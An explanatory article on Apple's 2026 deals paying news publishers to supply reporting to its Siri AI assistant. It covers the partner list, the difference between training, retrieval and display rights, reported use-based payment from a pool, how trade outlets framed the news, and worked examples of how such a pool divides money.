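# Apple's 2026 Siri AI News Deals and How AI Companies Pay Publishers

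## What did Apple announce, and what can a news licence for an AI assistant cover?

Siri AI is the assistant built into Apple's phones, tablets, computers and watches, and it composes answers to spoken or written questions. On 30 November 2026 Apple announced commercial agreements with more than 20 news organizations, including the Associated Press, the BBC, CNN and The Washington Post, that let Siri AI use their journalism in its answers. A contract that lets an AI company use a publisher's content in return for money or other benefits is usually called an AI licensing deal. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had already signed such deals, according to APH Networks' *Siri AI Needs Access to the News*, a repost of an article from the magazine PCMag.

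Apple has not disclosed what it pays. Most of what outsiders know about the scope of the deals comes from one short press release and a few statements by publishers, so the exact wording matters more than it usually does in corporate announcements.

### The announcement

Apple said in its release that "past and real-time reporting" from selected publications will go into Siri AI's "broad world knowledge responses". Apple (2026) used that phrase in June, when it first presented the assistant, to mean answers that Siri AI puts together from the web. Its examples were when and where to see the next solar eclipse and when a musician is coming to town. The news deals don't affect requests that Siri AI answers by looking through the user's own messages, emails and photos, such as a request for a hotel confirmation number.

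Apple also promises that Siri AI will link to the sources behind its answers, so users can read more on the publisher's own site or app. The programme's stated purpose is to make answers "more timely and accurate". Apple has some reason to care about accuracy, because it once had to withdraw AI-written news summaries that contained false headlines.

Apple's only reference to money is the word "commercial." The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool to Improve its Siri AI* reports that Apple divides a set pool of money among publishers according to use, citing two unnamed people familiar with the deals.

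### Who is on the list

Apple gives the names in alphabetical order, more or less. Sorted by type and country, they look like this:

| Type | Publishers |
|---|---|
| News agency | Associated Press (US) |
| Public broadcasters | BBC (UK); Australian Broadcasting Corporation (Australia); RNZ, or Radio New Zealand (New Zealand) |
| Commercial broadcasters | CNN, Newsmax (US) |
| Newspapers and newspaper groups | Los Angeles Times, The Washington Post, USA TODAY Co. (US); The Guardian, The Telegraph (UK); The Globe and Mail, Postmedia, Toronto Star (Canada); The Chosun Daily (South Korea) |
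| Magazines and magazine groups | The Atlantic, Condé Nast, Hearst, People Inc., Sports Illustrated (US) |
| Online news | Axios (US) |
| Local titles, all within USA TODAY Co. | The Arizona Republic, The Detroit News, The Indianapolis Star, The Tennessean (US) |

Some of these groupings are approximate. Hearst, for instance, owns newspapers and television stations as well as magazines, and Apple does not specify which of its businesses are participating.

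The list has 21 entries, leaving out the last row, whose four papers belong to a company already in the table. Welch (2026), in *Apple Partners With CNN, Associated Press on Siri AI Push*, gives the same figure, as "at least 21". But an entry can be a single newspaper, such as the Toronto Star, or a company with hundreds of them. USA TODAY Co., formerly Gannett, is one entry, and it said in a release about an earlier deal with Meta that it had more than 200 local publications. Inquisitr's *Apple brings CNN, BBC and AP journalism into Siri AI* (2026), from a newsroom that produces its stories with AI tools, relays a company statement that the Apple deal also includes more than 200 local newsrooms. Condé Nast (Vogue, The New Yorker, Wired), People Inc. and Postmedia also own many titles. "More than 20" is therefore a fair count of the names in Apple's release, but Siri AI may well be able to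 draw on several hundred publications.

Twelve of the 21 publishers are American, three are British and three are Canadian. Australia, New Zealand and South Korea have one each. Siri AI also works in French, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish, but Apple names no publisher from France, Japan, Brazil, Portugal, Spain or Spanish-speaking Latin America. Apple says it will add "global and regional publishers" to supply locally relevant news as the assistant reaches more users.

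The list Apple published on 30 November omits several of the largest news publishers: The New York Times, News Corp (the owner of The Wall Street Journal and The Times of London), Reuters, the Financial Times and Axel Springer (the German group that owns Bild and Politico). Any of them could still have a contract, because Apple introduces the list with "publishers such as" and closes it with "and many more, with additional publishers to come". Apple also sometimes names the owner and sometimes only the title, as with The Telegraph, so a parent company may be included through one of its papers without being named.

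### The assistant that will use the news

Siri AI is what Apple calls "an entirely new version" of Siri. Apple showed it to developers on 8 June 2026 and promised users a beta, or test version, later in the year. Apple released its yearly software updates on 14 September and extended Siri AI to more languages on 26 October. The assistant was still in beta at the end of November.

Many people cannot use Siri AI yet. It needs fairly recent hardware, which among phones means an iPhone 15 Pro or any model from the iPhone 16 onwards. Users under 13 have no access. In the European Union, Siri AI runs on Macs but not on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches, a delay that Apple attributed in June to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on large digital platforms. In June Apple also held Siri AI back from China while it worked through regulatory requirements there. Everyone else faces a daily limit,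 because Siri AI relies in part on models that run on Apple's servers. The limit varies with the complexity of the request and with demand, and Apple intends to sell expanded access later. If publishers' pay depends on use, these restrictions reduce it for now.

The models behind Siri AI come partly from Google. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, the two companies said that Apple had judged Google's AI technology "the most capable foundation for Apple Foundation Models" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri*, 2026). The Information identifies the technology as Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Apple and Google did not disclose the terms. Bloomberg had reported in late 2025, before the deal was final, that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year, and people still cite that figure. Apple's own releases on Siri AI mention Apple Foundation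 Models but not Google.

Apple is therefore buying language ability from Google and current reporting from publishers. Google's model can understand a question and write a fluent reply, but it learns from text collected before a certain date, so it can't cover this morning's news on its own. *Siri AI Is Getting Better at the News* describes gaps in Siri AI's knowledge of current events, which Voorhees noticed over the summer while testing the new Mac software for MacStories. He expects the publishers' reporting to help fill those gaps.

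### Training, retrieval and display

A publisher that signs with an AI company may be selling one or more of three permissions. They are easy to confuse because the same article can be used under all three.

Training is the use of text to build or adjust a model before anyone asks it a question. The developer runs enormous quantities of writing through the model and gradually changes its internal numbers to make it better at predicting what comes next. If someone later asks an assistant how a run-off election works, the model can answer without opening any article, using patterns it picked up from a great many pages, probably including newspaper articles.

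Retrieval happens later, at the moment of the question. Google's word for it is grounding. Someone asks whether the trains are running after last night's storm, and no amount of earlier training will help with that. The system turns the question into a search, finds a local paper's report from an hour ago, and hands the relevant passages to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer in its own words from what it has just received, and the system can attach a link to the report. (This is the technique in general. Apple's release contains no technical account of how Siri AI does it.)

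Display means showing the user the publisher's own words or pictures. When someone asks for the headlines, for example, the phone shows a newspaper's headline, photograph and opening paragraph unchanged. This doesn't require AI. Apple has already held display rights through Apple News+, a subscription service for reading whole articles in Apple's app. MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content to Power Siri* (2026) reports that Apple has worked with publishers on the service since 2019, though some disliked the terms and left. Voorhees points out that many of the publishers in the Siri AI programme already appear in Apple News.

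Selling training rights is closer to selling a copy of an archive outright, while selling retrieval rights is closer to renting out access. Once a developer has trained a model on an archive, the effect remains in the model after the contract ends, and it is hard to tell how much a particular article contributed to a particular sentence. With retrieval, the AI company can log which article its system fetched and when, and it can stop fetching on the day the licence expires.

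Apple's wording best fits retrieval, because it describes what happens after a user asks a question. The company writes of integrating reporting into responses, letting Siri AI "reference" current sources, and linking to the sources "referenced to generate the answer". The reported method of payment also suggests retrieval, because paying by use requires uses that can be counted.

The word "past" does not necessarily imply training, even though developers train on old articles. An assistant can also fetch an old article to answer a question. If someone asks how long a bridge has been closed, the useful article may be four years old. Publishers' own wording is no clearer. USA TODAY Co. described its agreement with Meta as access to "new and archival content" that Meta's apps and devices could "feature", but those words alone do not show which permissions it granted. Welch's article describes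 the partnerships as allowing Siri AI to "digest" past and current reports, a verb that could easily cover training but that Apple did not use.

Apple did not say whether the deals let it train models on the publishers' work, which is the use publishers are fighting over. Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Taps News Publishers to Power Responses From Siri AI* (2026), a Reuters report, placed the deals in the context of publishers' growing legal efforts to stop AI companies from training models on their content without permission. Engadget's *Apple is reportedly turning to publishers for help with Siri AI*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported in August that Apple had secured training rights in earlier agreements with publishers, whereas the talks then under way concerned delivering current news through the assistant. Some of the publishers on the November list may therefore have sold Apple training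 rights already, and the new contracts could also include such rights or expressly exclude them. Apple has also not explained whether Google may see or keep any of the reporting that passes through a system built on Google's models.

Apple is less clear about what Siri AI will display. It writes that the partnerships will "help deliver news content within Siri AI responses", which could equally mean quoted paragraphs or a paraphrase with a link underneath. Links are the only visible element Apple commits to. A contract would typically settle how many of a publisher's own words Siri AI may show. This matters commercially because a reader who gets the key paragraph on the phone's screen has less reason to tap the link.

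A licence to retrieve news also does not oblige the assistant to prefer licensed sources or to cite them well. Scire (2026) tried Siri AI on the day of the announcement for *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*, an article in Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about the news business. She found the answers reasonable but the links poor. A question about Boston produced links to the homepages of The Boston Globe and two local television stations, none of them on Apple's list. When asked for the day's top news, Siri AI gave five items but only two links, one to a USA TODAY Co. article on Yahoo News and the other to a roundup by a site called DailyAI. It gave no source links for the weekend's three top stories. Because this was one reporter asking a few questions of a beta, on the first day of a programme that Apple says is only beginning, the results may not reflect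 the product's settled behaviour. They do show that Siri AI draws on the open web well beyond its paid partners, and that on 30 November it did not yet reliably provide the promised links to sources.

### What the Associated Press said about its own deal

The clearest statement from a publisher came from the Associated Press, the only news agency on the list. In *AP news is now available through Siri AI*, it announced "a new commercial agreement" with Apple on the same day. The title describes the arrangement as already in operation, whereas Apple mostly uses the future tense and writes that reporting "will be integrated". Both can be true if AP's material went live at once and other publishers' will follow. The answers that Scire described contained no link to AP, but this is weak evidence about what the system had read, because an agency's reporting often reaches readers through other outlets'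 sites.

AP describes the deal as making its news and information available to Siri AI's users. Like Apple's description, this is consistent with retrieval or display and leaves open whether the deal covers training. Kristin Heitmann, AP's chief revenue officer, said that technology companies increasingly rely on the agency alongside its traditional media customers. The deal is a smaller change for AP than it would be for a newspaper, because news agencies have always sold reporting for others to publish. Heitmann added that technology companies and the news industry need commercial models that "both protect intellectual property and provide fair compensation". She did not disclose Apple's compensation or how the two sides had agreed on it.

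## What is known about what Apple pays?

Outsiders know more about how Apple pays publishers than about how much. Apple has described the deals only as "commercial", and it did not respond when Scire asked for comment on the day of the announcement. Everything more specific comes from reporters' unnamed sources.

Two news reports make it very likely that Apple pays publishers, and according to both, payment depends on how much Siri AI uses a publisher's work. The word "commercial" alone does not establish that Apple pays cash, because a publisher might join in return for visitors to its site or better terms elsewhere in Apple's business.

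### Two reports, before and after the signing

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 12 August, while Apple was still negotiating. Alexandra Bruell reported that Apple had approached publishers in recent months about multiyear agreements. According to some of her sources, Apple had proposed a "variable compensation plan", under which it would pay partners when it used their content, and had discussed "a possible nine-figure budget" for the payments. Mendes's *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access* quotes both passages and adds that Apple declined to comment. As Engadget pointed out, the Journal did not name the publishers, so we can't tell from the August report whether The New York Times, for example, turned Apple down or never received an offer.

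The Information published its two sources' account of the pool on 30 November, after Apple had struck the deals. The headline calls it a "revenue pool", which could mean a share of whatever Siri AI earns. That share would grow once Apple starts selling expanded access to the assistant. But the article describes money that Apple "has set aside", which sounds more like a budget. Apple's release contains no hint of a revenue share either, according to *Apple partners with news organisations to expand access to news content* (2026), a short post on a German blog about Apple.

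The November report is stronger evidence about the form of payment because its sources were describing contracts, while the Journal's were describing an offer. It had only two sources, and someone at one publisher may know that publisher's contract well but little about the others. Still, the two reports came three and a half months apart, and both describe payment by use. Their sources may overlap, so this isn't quite independent confirmation, but payment by use is about as well established as an unconfirmed contract term can be.

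Whether Apple uses a pool at all is a little less certain. The Journal's description would also fit a fixed price for each use. Apple's bill would then grow as people asked Siri AI more questions about the news, whereas a pool would limit it.

### Why the August budget is not the price

The "nine-figure" budget is the number readers are most likely to have heard, but it is much weaker evidence than the reports on the form of payment. Apple had only discussed it, the Journal called it "possible", and Apple and the publishers still had months of bargaining ahead. The sum could have risen, fallen or come to cover something different before anyone signed.

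"Nine figures" could also mean anything from $100 million to $999 million, and the Journal's sentence doesn't specify whether the budget covers one year or a whole multiyear term. If the term is five years, as in News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, Apple could spend as little as $100 million over the term, or $20 million a year for all its partners together. It could also spend as much as $999 million every year. Both amounts fit what the Journal's sources said. The news budget could therefore be nearly as large as the planned yearly payment for Google's model reported in Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025), or about a fiftieth of it.

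Apple may spend less than its budget. The Next Web's *Apple wants to pay publishers per use, not per year* treats the figure as a ceiling for the whole programme. Apple will spend less than that if it pays a fixed price per use and few people ask about the news, but it will spend the full amount if it divides the entire pool every year regardless of how much people use Siri AI. The Information's phrase "out of a pool" could describe either arrangement, because it does not establish whether Apple keeps any money left over.

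Some coverage dropped these qualifications within about a day. Katz (2026), *Apple Eyes 9-Figure Deals to Pay Publishers for AI Content*, describes a single budget in the text, but the plural "Deals" in the headline could lead readers to think each publisher would get $100 million or more. PhoneArena's *Apple offers publishers 100 million so your iPhone doesn't lie* gives Apple's offer as $100 million, the smallest nine-figure sum, and then explains nine figures as "hundreds of millions of dollars". Reports of a $100 million Apple news deal probably derive from the Journal's sentence.

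### What counts as a use, and who does the counting

A deal's value to a publisher depends on terms that neither side has published, so it could not be worked out even from an exact figure for the pool. In August, TechRepublic's *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for Siri AI Content* (2026) listed attribution, linking, usage reporting and the calculation of variable payments as unresolved. Apple and its partners have presumably resolved them privately since then.

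How Apple defines a use probably matters most. Suppose someone asks whether a hurricane will reach Florida. Siri AI finds eight articles, each from a different publisher, passes four of them to the model, and links to two under its answer. The user taps neither link. Eight publishers would earn something if Apple counts the articles its system found, four if it counts the articles the model received, two if it counts links, and none if it counts taps.

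Uses are harder to count when many people ask the same question. On election night, a million people may ask who won. An assistant can write one answer from one newspaper's report, store it, and show it to everyone. Apple could reasonably count that as one use or a million, so the newspaper's earnings that month could depend heavily on how the contract defines a use.

Republished articles also make it unclear who gets credit. Of the seven links in Scire's test, only one led to a named partner's work, the USA TODAY Co. article on Yahoo News. Credit for it might go to USA TODAY Co., to Yahoo or to nobody. This could affect a large part of the Associated Press's business, since so much of its reporting appears on other organizations' sites. The links below Siri AI's answer on the weekend's news went to a small South African site called The Profiler and to a press release about supply chains.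 If Apple counted only links, its named partners would have earned nothing from that answer, even if the model had relied on their reporting. A few questions on the day of the announcement can't show how Apple counts, but they show that different definitions could give very different results.

Whatever the definition, Apple keeps the count. A publisher's servers record when Apple's system fetches a page and when a reader arrives from a link, but not which answers drew on the article. If the publisher sends its stories to Apple in a feed, it may not see the fetching either. The Next Web therefore regards usage data as a test of the whole arrangement, because a publisher can't check the payment without seeing the count. PYMNTS's *Apple Discusses Paying Publishers to Improve Siri* (2026) is more hopeful and suggests that payment by use could show publishers how often an AI service relies on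 them. That would happen only if the contract obliged Apple to report the numbers in useful detail.

The right to audit would go further, since it would let an outside accountant inspect Apple's records. This would be valuable because Siri handles so many requests. *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (Rijo, 2026) puts the number at 2.5 billion a day. Most of those must be for timers, messages and the like, but if even one in a thousand concerned the news, Apple would have 2.5 million news answers to attribute every day, and a small systematic error would shift a significant amount of money from one publisher to another. Apple could withhold individual questions for privacy reasons and still supply totals by publisher, article or country.

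### Guarantees, the shape of the pool and the length of the deal

Most agreements between AI companies and news organizations have guaranteed the publisher a fee in return for broad access. The Next Web contrasts this with Apple's proposal, which it describes as having no guaranteed minimum, so a publisher that Siri AI rarely uses would rarely earn anything. That is a fair reading of what the Journal reported in August, but the signed contracts may include a minimum alongside payment by use. For example, Apple could promise a newspaper a hypothetical $1 million a year and pay more only in years when the newspaper's use-based earnings exceeded that.

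A guaranteed minimum payment would be most valuable to publishers now, while Siri AI's daily limits and its absence from European iPhones hold down use. Without one, publishers share the risk of a slow start with Apple but have no say over when the restrictions end. A guaranteed fee is also a much safer basis for hiring reporters than a forecast of what people will ask their phones.

Apple may run one pool for the whole world or a separate one for each country or language. The Chosun Daily would compete with every English-language publisher on the list in a single pool, but might have few rivals in a Korean one. Apple also intends to add publishers, which will reduce what the existing ones earn unless the pool grows too.

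The Journal described the proposal as "multiyear", but the length of any signed contract is unknown. A long contract secures the seller's income, but that is less of an advantage here than usual. If the pool is fixed for five years and Siri AI becomes far more popular in the second, publishers will supply much more news for the same money, and would want a short term or the right to reopen the price. If Siri AI disappoints, a long contract would be very good for publishers if it guaranteed payment, but worth almost nothing otherwise.

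### Training, exclusivity and mistakes

Payment by use does not fit training very well, because training happens before any use can be counted. If the new contracts include training rights and Apple pays only for uses in answers, publishers have in effect given the training rights away. If Apple pays separately for training, the pool is only part of the price. If the contracts forbid training, a publisher can still sell those rights elsewhere, or to Apple later. Two publishers could therefore receive the same amount for different rights.

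Complete exclusivity is unlikely, since one of Apple's partners, USA TODAY Co., already has an agreement with Meta. Without exclusivity, a modest payment can be worth accepting, because the reporting already exists and supplying it to one more assistant costs little. Milder forms of exclusivity could still be expensive for publishers. Apple might, for example, have asked for a promise that no rival gets better terms. A publisher that accepted a low price from Apple on that condition would have lowered its price for everyone.

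Publishers have particular reason to care about liability for errors when dealing with Apple, because the news summaries it withdrew put false reports under the names of real outlets. The Next Web recalls one that attributed to the BBC a false report that the suspect in the killing of an American insurance executive had shot himself. Others attributed false reports of an arrest to The New York Times and of a sacking to The Washington Post. Apple suspended the feature for news apps in January 2025 after publishers complained. The BBC and the Post are now among its partners.

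If Siri AI makes a similar mistake and the person concerned sues, the contract should determine who pays for the defence and any damages. Publishers would want Apple to cover errors that its system introduces. Apple would probably want publishers to cover errors in their own articles that Siri AI repeats. A small publisher that agreed to this without a limit on its liability could lose more in one case than it would earn over the whole contract. It would also want the power to have false answers corrected quickly, because its name would be attached to them.

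Finally, Apple may have offered different contracts to different partners. A large publisher may have obtained a guarantee that a small one did not, or a formula that gives more weight to each use of its work. The BBC, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and RNZ are public broadcasters, and they may care more about accuracy and clear labelling than about the fee. If one partner reveals its terms, they will therefore be only moderate evidence of what the other 20 agreed to.

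### Whether company accounts could reveal the sum

Apple's accounts probably won't show how much it pays publishers. Rijo reported in early November, before the announcement, that Apple now books Siri AI's server costs under the cost of sales of its Services business. Payments to publishers could plausibly go in the same place, where they would be one item among many. Apple could also spend $100 million or even $999 million a year on news without having to explain it to investors. Rijo puts the company's operating expenses at up to $20.8 billion in a single quarter, or roughly $83 billion a year at that rate, so the smaller sum would equal about 0.1% of them and the larger about 1.2%.

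Publishers' accounts are more likely to be informative than Apple's, because a few million dollars matters much more to a newspaper group. Apple announced the deals on 30 November, so the first results to include any of the income will be those for the quarter ending in December, which companies normally publish early the next year. Even then, a publisher may add Apple's money to its other licensing income and report only the total.

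### What Apple offered for archives in 2023

Apple has tried to license journalism for AI before, on different terms. On 22 December 2023 The New York Times reported that Apple had opened negotiations in recent weeks with Condé Nast, NBC News and IAC, which then owned People and Better Homes and Gardens. According to Reuters (2023), which summarized the report, Apple wanted permission to use their material in developing generative AI (systems that produce text or images). It had floated "multiyear deals worth at least $50 million" to license archives of articles. Slashdot's *Apple Explores AI Deals With News Publishers* reproduces that wording, which doesn't make clear whether $50 million was the minimum for each publisher or for all the deals together. It doesn't give the number of years either.

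Some publishers were optimistic and liked that Apple had asked, when other AI companies had trained on published news without asking. Others found the terms "too expansive", according to MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Partner With Major Publishers to Train AI* (2023), and Apple was vague about how it would apply the technology to news. AppleInsider's *Apple offers publishers millions for AI access to archives* also reports worries that using the archives could cause legal trouble and that Apple could end up competing with the publishers that supplied them.

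The $50 million is not a useful guide to the 2026 price. In 2023 Apple wanted old articles to build a model with, and it was apparently ready to name a sum in advance. By August 2026 it wanted current reporting for answers, and it proposed payments based on use. The later offer gives publishers a better idea of what Apple will do with their material, but much less idea of what they will earn.

Apple did complete some agreements of the earlier kind, with AI training rights. Mendes and PYMNTS both relay the Journal's mention of the deals, but neither names the publishers or the prices. None of the reports links these agreements to the 2023 talks. Condé Nast and People Inc., which publishes magazines that belonged to IAC, are partners in the Siri AI programme, but NBC News is not on Apple's list. If either magazine group had already sold Apple its archive, its Siri AI payments alone would understate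 what Apple has paid for its journalism.

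## How did the news industry's own outlets report the deals?

Apple disclosed so little about the money that every outlet covering the deals had to decide how to describe it. Outlets that write for publishers had the most reason to be accurate, because some of their readers may have to negotiate with Apple next. These outlets' headlines ranged from a near copy of Apple's own to an unqualified statement that Apple will pay.

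### Apple's wording, and who kept it

Apple titled its press release "Apple partners with news organizations to expand access to news content". It used "partner" or "partnership" five times, including in the headline, and never used "pay", "license" or "compensation". The only fee in the release is one users will eventually pay for expanded access to features such as Siri AI.

"Access" can mean users' access to news, as in Apple's headline, or Apple's permission to use the publishers' reporting, as in the contracts. Apple is presumably paying for that permission. Someone who read only the headline would not realize that publishers had sold anything.

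*Apple Announces Partnership with News Organizations to Expand access to News Content* (2026), a staff item from the US publishers' trade body News/Media Alliance, repeats Apple's phrase almost unchanged. The title capitalizes its other main words but leaves "access" in lowercase, probably because someone pasted the phrase from the release. The item's one-line description also follows Apple's first sentence, but changes "a broad range" of publishers to "a large collection".

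The News/Media Alliance has an interest in price, since it runs an AI licensing programme for its members. But it may have avoided the subject because those members probably include both publishers that signed with Apple and publishers that did not, or because competition law makes a trade body careful about discussing the prices that rival members accept. Its staff may also have just wanted to get the news out quickly. A publisher would have learned nothing from the headline and description that Apple had not already announced.

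### Editor and Publisher's account

Editor and Publisher, an American trade magazine for the news business with an archive going back to 1905, wrote its own headline and summary instead of reprinting the release. Its headline was *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*. "Strikes AI deals" describes a bargain between two sides, which "partners with" does not. Readers at smaller papers would also notice the word "local", since they might otherwise assume that Apple wanted only famous names.

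The magazine's summary notes that the deals' financial terms remain undisclosed. It also raises good questions for publishers that Apple had no reason to raise, about the value of original journalism, "publishers' negotiating power" and whether AI licensing could bring in meaningful traffic and revenue. The summary adds judgement to the release but no new information, because anyone could count the names on Apple's list and see that no price was given.

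In places the summary is closer to Apple's view than the headline is. It describes the arrangement as "extending the reach of their journalism to Apple users", which makes it sound like a service to publishers. It also says Apple offered a partnership to more than 20 organizations, when more than 20 had accepted one. Nobody outside the talks knows how many received an offer, and that number would help answer the magazine's question about negotiating power. If Apple approached 25 publishers and 21 signed, the terms were probably attractive, but if it approached 100, most either thought they could do better or were still negotiating.

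### The outlets that wrote about payment

Nieman Lab's headline was "Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers". This is much more useful to a publisher because it makes clear who is paying whom, but it goes slightly beyond the evidence. Scire opens by writing that Apple "will begin paying publishers for news content, the tech company announced on Monday". Apple announced commercial partnerships and left readers to infer the payments.

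The inference is very likely right, but it rests on unnamed sources rather than the announcement. Scire cites The Information's report further down and qualifies it with "reportedly". The word "begin" is also doubtful, because Apple had made licensing agreements before.

Nieman Lab ran the article as a link post, a short item whose headline links to someone else's page, in this case Apple's release. Scire did more than the format requires. She asked Apple for comment, tried the assistant herself, and linked to her own article of 13 August, which ran under the headline that Apple "may start paying publishers". She quotes no critics of the deals and no supporters outside Apple. Apple did not reply to her, and a reader could guess from this that the price is secret, but she doesn't say so outright.

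The only new facts about the money came from The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool*, which reported that Apple pays from a pool, based on use. The Information writes mainly for people in technology and finance, and it tagged the article with Apple's stock symbol. Publishers who wanted to know how their industry's contracts worked therefore had to rely on a technology publication, or on Scire to relay its findings. Readers can't tell whether the article's two sources work for Apple or for a publisher, or what they hoped to gain by talking.

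Telecompaper, a telecoms business outlet, reported briefly in *Apple signs up news publishers to support Siri AI responses* that the partnerships compensate news sources for their journalism and that the financial details remain undisclosed. Like Scire, Telecompaper inferred payment from the word "commercial", but it attributed the payments to Apple's announcement less directly. Apart from The Information's findings, its report fairly summarizes what outsiders knew on the day of the announcement.

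### How general and entertainment news compared

TheWrap, which covers entertainment and media, had a headline about money in August and one about the product in November. Katz's August headline, based on the Journal's reporting, referred to "9-Figure Deals to Pay Publishers". Welch's November headline, based on Apple's release, was "Apple Partners With CNN, Associated Press on Siri AI Push". Apple had signed contracts by then, so payment was more certain than in August, but the headline didn't mention it. Two headlines by two writers can't prove much. The simplest explanation is that each writer used the language of their source. Welch also called the publications "respected", which is slightly warmer than anything in Apple's release.

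Timing probably mattered as well. TheWrap published at 11:11 a.m. New York time, and Nieman Lab at 2:36 p.m. The Information's report was out in time for Scire to link to it, but Welch may have had little except the release.

Timing doesn't explain everything, though. The Deccan Chronicle, an Indian newspaper, ran its Reuters report more than ten hours after Scire's article, although Reuters may have written it much earlier, and the headline was still about the product: "Apple Taps News Publishers to Power Responses From Siri AI". The report's second sentence helps explain why publishers would sign. It says they are struggling with a fall in referral traffic, meaning visitors who arrive through links on other sites, as search engines introduce AI-generated answers. Apple presents its promised links as a convenience for users, but a publisher would see them as a possible replacement for visitors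 it is losing elsewhere.

Reuters also has an interest in the subject, because it sells news and competes with the Associated Press. Apple's published list includes the Associated Press but not Reuters.

A headline about the product can be the right choice for some outlets. In MacStories, Voorhees wrote that Siri AI "Is Getting Better at the News." The site's readers are Apple enthusiasts who will use the assistant and have no stake in what Apple pays publishers.

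| Outlet | Emphasis of the headline | What it tells readers about the business side |
|---|---|---|
| News/Media Alliance | Access | The partnerships are commercial |
| Editor and Publisher | Deals | Terms undisclosed; questions about bargaining power and revenue |
| Nieman Lab, by Scire | Payment | Apple will pay, reportedly according to use |
| The Information | Payment | Apple pays according to use, from a pool |
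| Telecompaper | Product | Publishers receive compensation; no financial details |
| TheWrap in November, by Welch | Partnership and product | The partnerships are commercial |
| Reuters, in the Deccan Chronicle | Product | Publishers are losing referral traffic and taking legal action |

### A more critical model from August

The trade press can be much tougher on AI deals than most of these headlines suggest. *The prisoner's dilemma* (Ponsford, 2026), an article in Press Gazette, a British outlet covering the news business, is about the deals that Google was offering British publishers. It appeared on 4 August, eight days before the Journal broke the story of Apple's talks, so it does not assess Apple.

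In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by giving in, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all held out. Ponsford grants that Google's deals bring short-term cash and some traffic, but asks whether publishers are accepting them at the expense of the industry's future. A blunter alternative headline on the article refers to "short-term gain but long-term woe".

The same question applies to Apple's deals, though the answer may be different. A publisher that refuses Apple's money can't stop Siri AI from answering questions about the news, because Siri AI can often use a rival's report of the same event. Refusing would achieve little unless many publishers did it together. On the other hand, Siri AI is new and many people can't use it yet, so a publisher risks less by turning down Apple than by turning down Google, which controls much of its traffic. Editor and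 Publisher's mention of negotiating power hints at this argument, but nothing in Apple's headline or the trade body's near copy suggests it.

### Disclosure by publishers that Apple pays

Apple did not name Nieman Lab, Editor and Publisher, The Information or TheWrap among its partners. Reporters at the news organizations that did sign are in a more awkward position, because they cover a company that has a contract with their employer.

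The Associated Press disclosed its agreement on the day of the announcement, but in a corporate press release rather than a news story. AP borrowed much of the release's wording from Apple. It describes Siri AI as "more conversational and personal" and built to protect privacy, while Apple calls it "more capable and conversational" and makes the same point about privacy. AP also repeats Apple's phrase about expanding access to news content, and directs readers to a page on how to get started with the assistant. Such wording is normal in a press release, and business partners often agree on it in advance. But readers expect AP to report on Apple sceptically, so they need to know about the contract when they read that reporting.

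Disclosure is harder for a news agency than for a newspaper because other outlets republish the agency's stories. The agency would have to put the disclosure in the text of each relevant story so that those outlets republish it too.

CNN, The Guardian and the BBC face the same conflict of interest. If Siri AI produced false summaries like those Apple withdrew in 2025, the BBC would have to report on them while being Apple's business partner, and perhaps with its own name on them.

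Payment by use adds to the conflict of interest by giving a publisher a small financial stake in Siri AI's success, since the publisher may earn more as more people ask the assistant about the news. A publisher on a flat fee receives the same amount over the contract however well Siri AI does. Even with payment by use, a single favourable review would not noticeably change what the reviewer's employer earns. The greater danger is probably that an editor hesitates over a damaging story about Apple shortly before the contract comes up for renewal, which could happen under either payment method.

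One sentence at the end of a story would be enough to disclose the arrangement. It should state that Apple pays the publisher to use its journalism in Siri AI and, if applicable, that the amount depends on how much of it Siri AI uses. AP's phrase "commercial agreement" would be too vague.

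## How does a payment pool based on use divide the money?

The Information's two sources described a sum that Apple has set aside and divides according to use. The simplest formula for this gives each publisher the same share of the money as it has of the uses:

Payment to a publisher = pool × (that publisher's uses ÷ all publishers' uses)

Apple's contracts may contain something more complicated, but in any version a publisher's income depends on how much Siri AI uses everyone else's work as well as its own, which isn't true of a flat fee or a fixed price per use. (Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, also pays publishers from a pool.)

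### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the pool is $100 million a year and Siri AI uses its partners' articles 5 billion times a year, or about 2.5 million news answers a day with five or six sources each. Each use then earns 2 cents. A newspaper with 200 million uses, or 4% of the total, gets $4 million.

If Siri AI became twice as popular and every partner's uses doubled, the newspaper would have 400 million uses out of 10 billion. Its share would still be 4%, so it would still get $4 million, but the payment per use would fall from 2 cents to 1 cent. At a fixed rate of 2 cents, the newspaper would get $8 million, and Apple's total bill would double to $200 million.

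If new partners join and the newspaper's share drops to 3%, it gets $3 million, even though Siri AI may be using its articles as often as before. The newspaper gains from a pool mainly when use of its articles grows faster than use of other publishers' articles. If only its uses doubled, it would have 400 million out of 5.2 billion, or 7.7%, and would earn almost as much as at the fixed rate.

| Change | Flat fee of $4 million | 2 cents a use | Share of a $100 million pool |
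|---|---|---|---|
| Every partner's use doubles | $4 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| Every partner's use halves | $4 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Only the newspaper's use doubles | $4 million | $8 million | $7.7 million |
| Only the newspaper's use halves | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| New partners join; the newspaper's use stays the same | $4 million | $4 million | $3 million |

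With a flat fee, Apple could overpay if few people ask Siri AI about the news, and the publisher could be underpaid if millions do. With a per-use rate, the publisher's income rises and falls with use, and Apple's bill has no upper limit. A pool caps Apple's bill and also protects publishers as a group when use falls, provided that Apple pays out the whole sum. But no single publisher can know its share in advance.

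Yearly payments depend as much on the period the deal covers as on the total. If the $100 million covers three years, the pool is $33.3 million a year, each use earns about two-thirds of a cent, and the newspaper gets about $1.3 million a year.

### Which articles count as used

The formula requires a count of uses for each publisher, so Apple has to decide which sources contributed to each answer, and possibly how much. This is called attribution. As in the earlier hurricane example, Apple could count the articles its system retrieved, the ones that shaped the answer, or the ones linked underneath.

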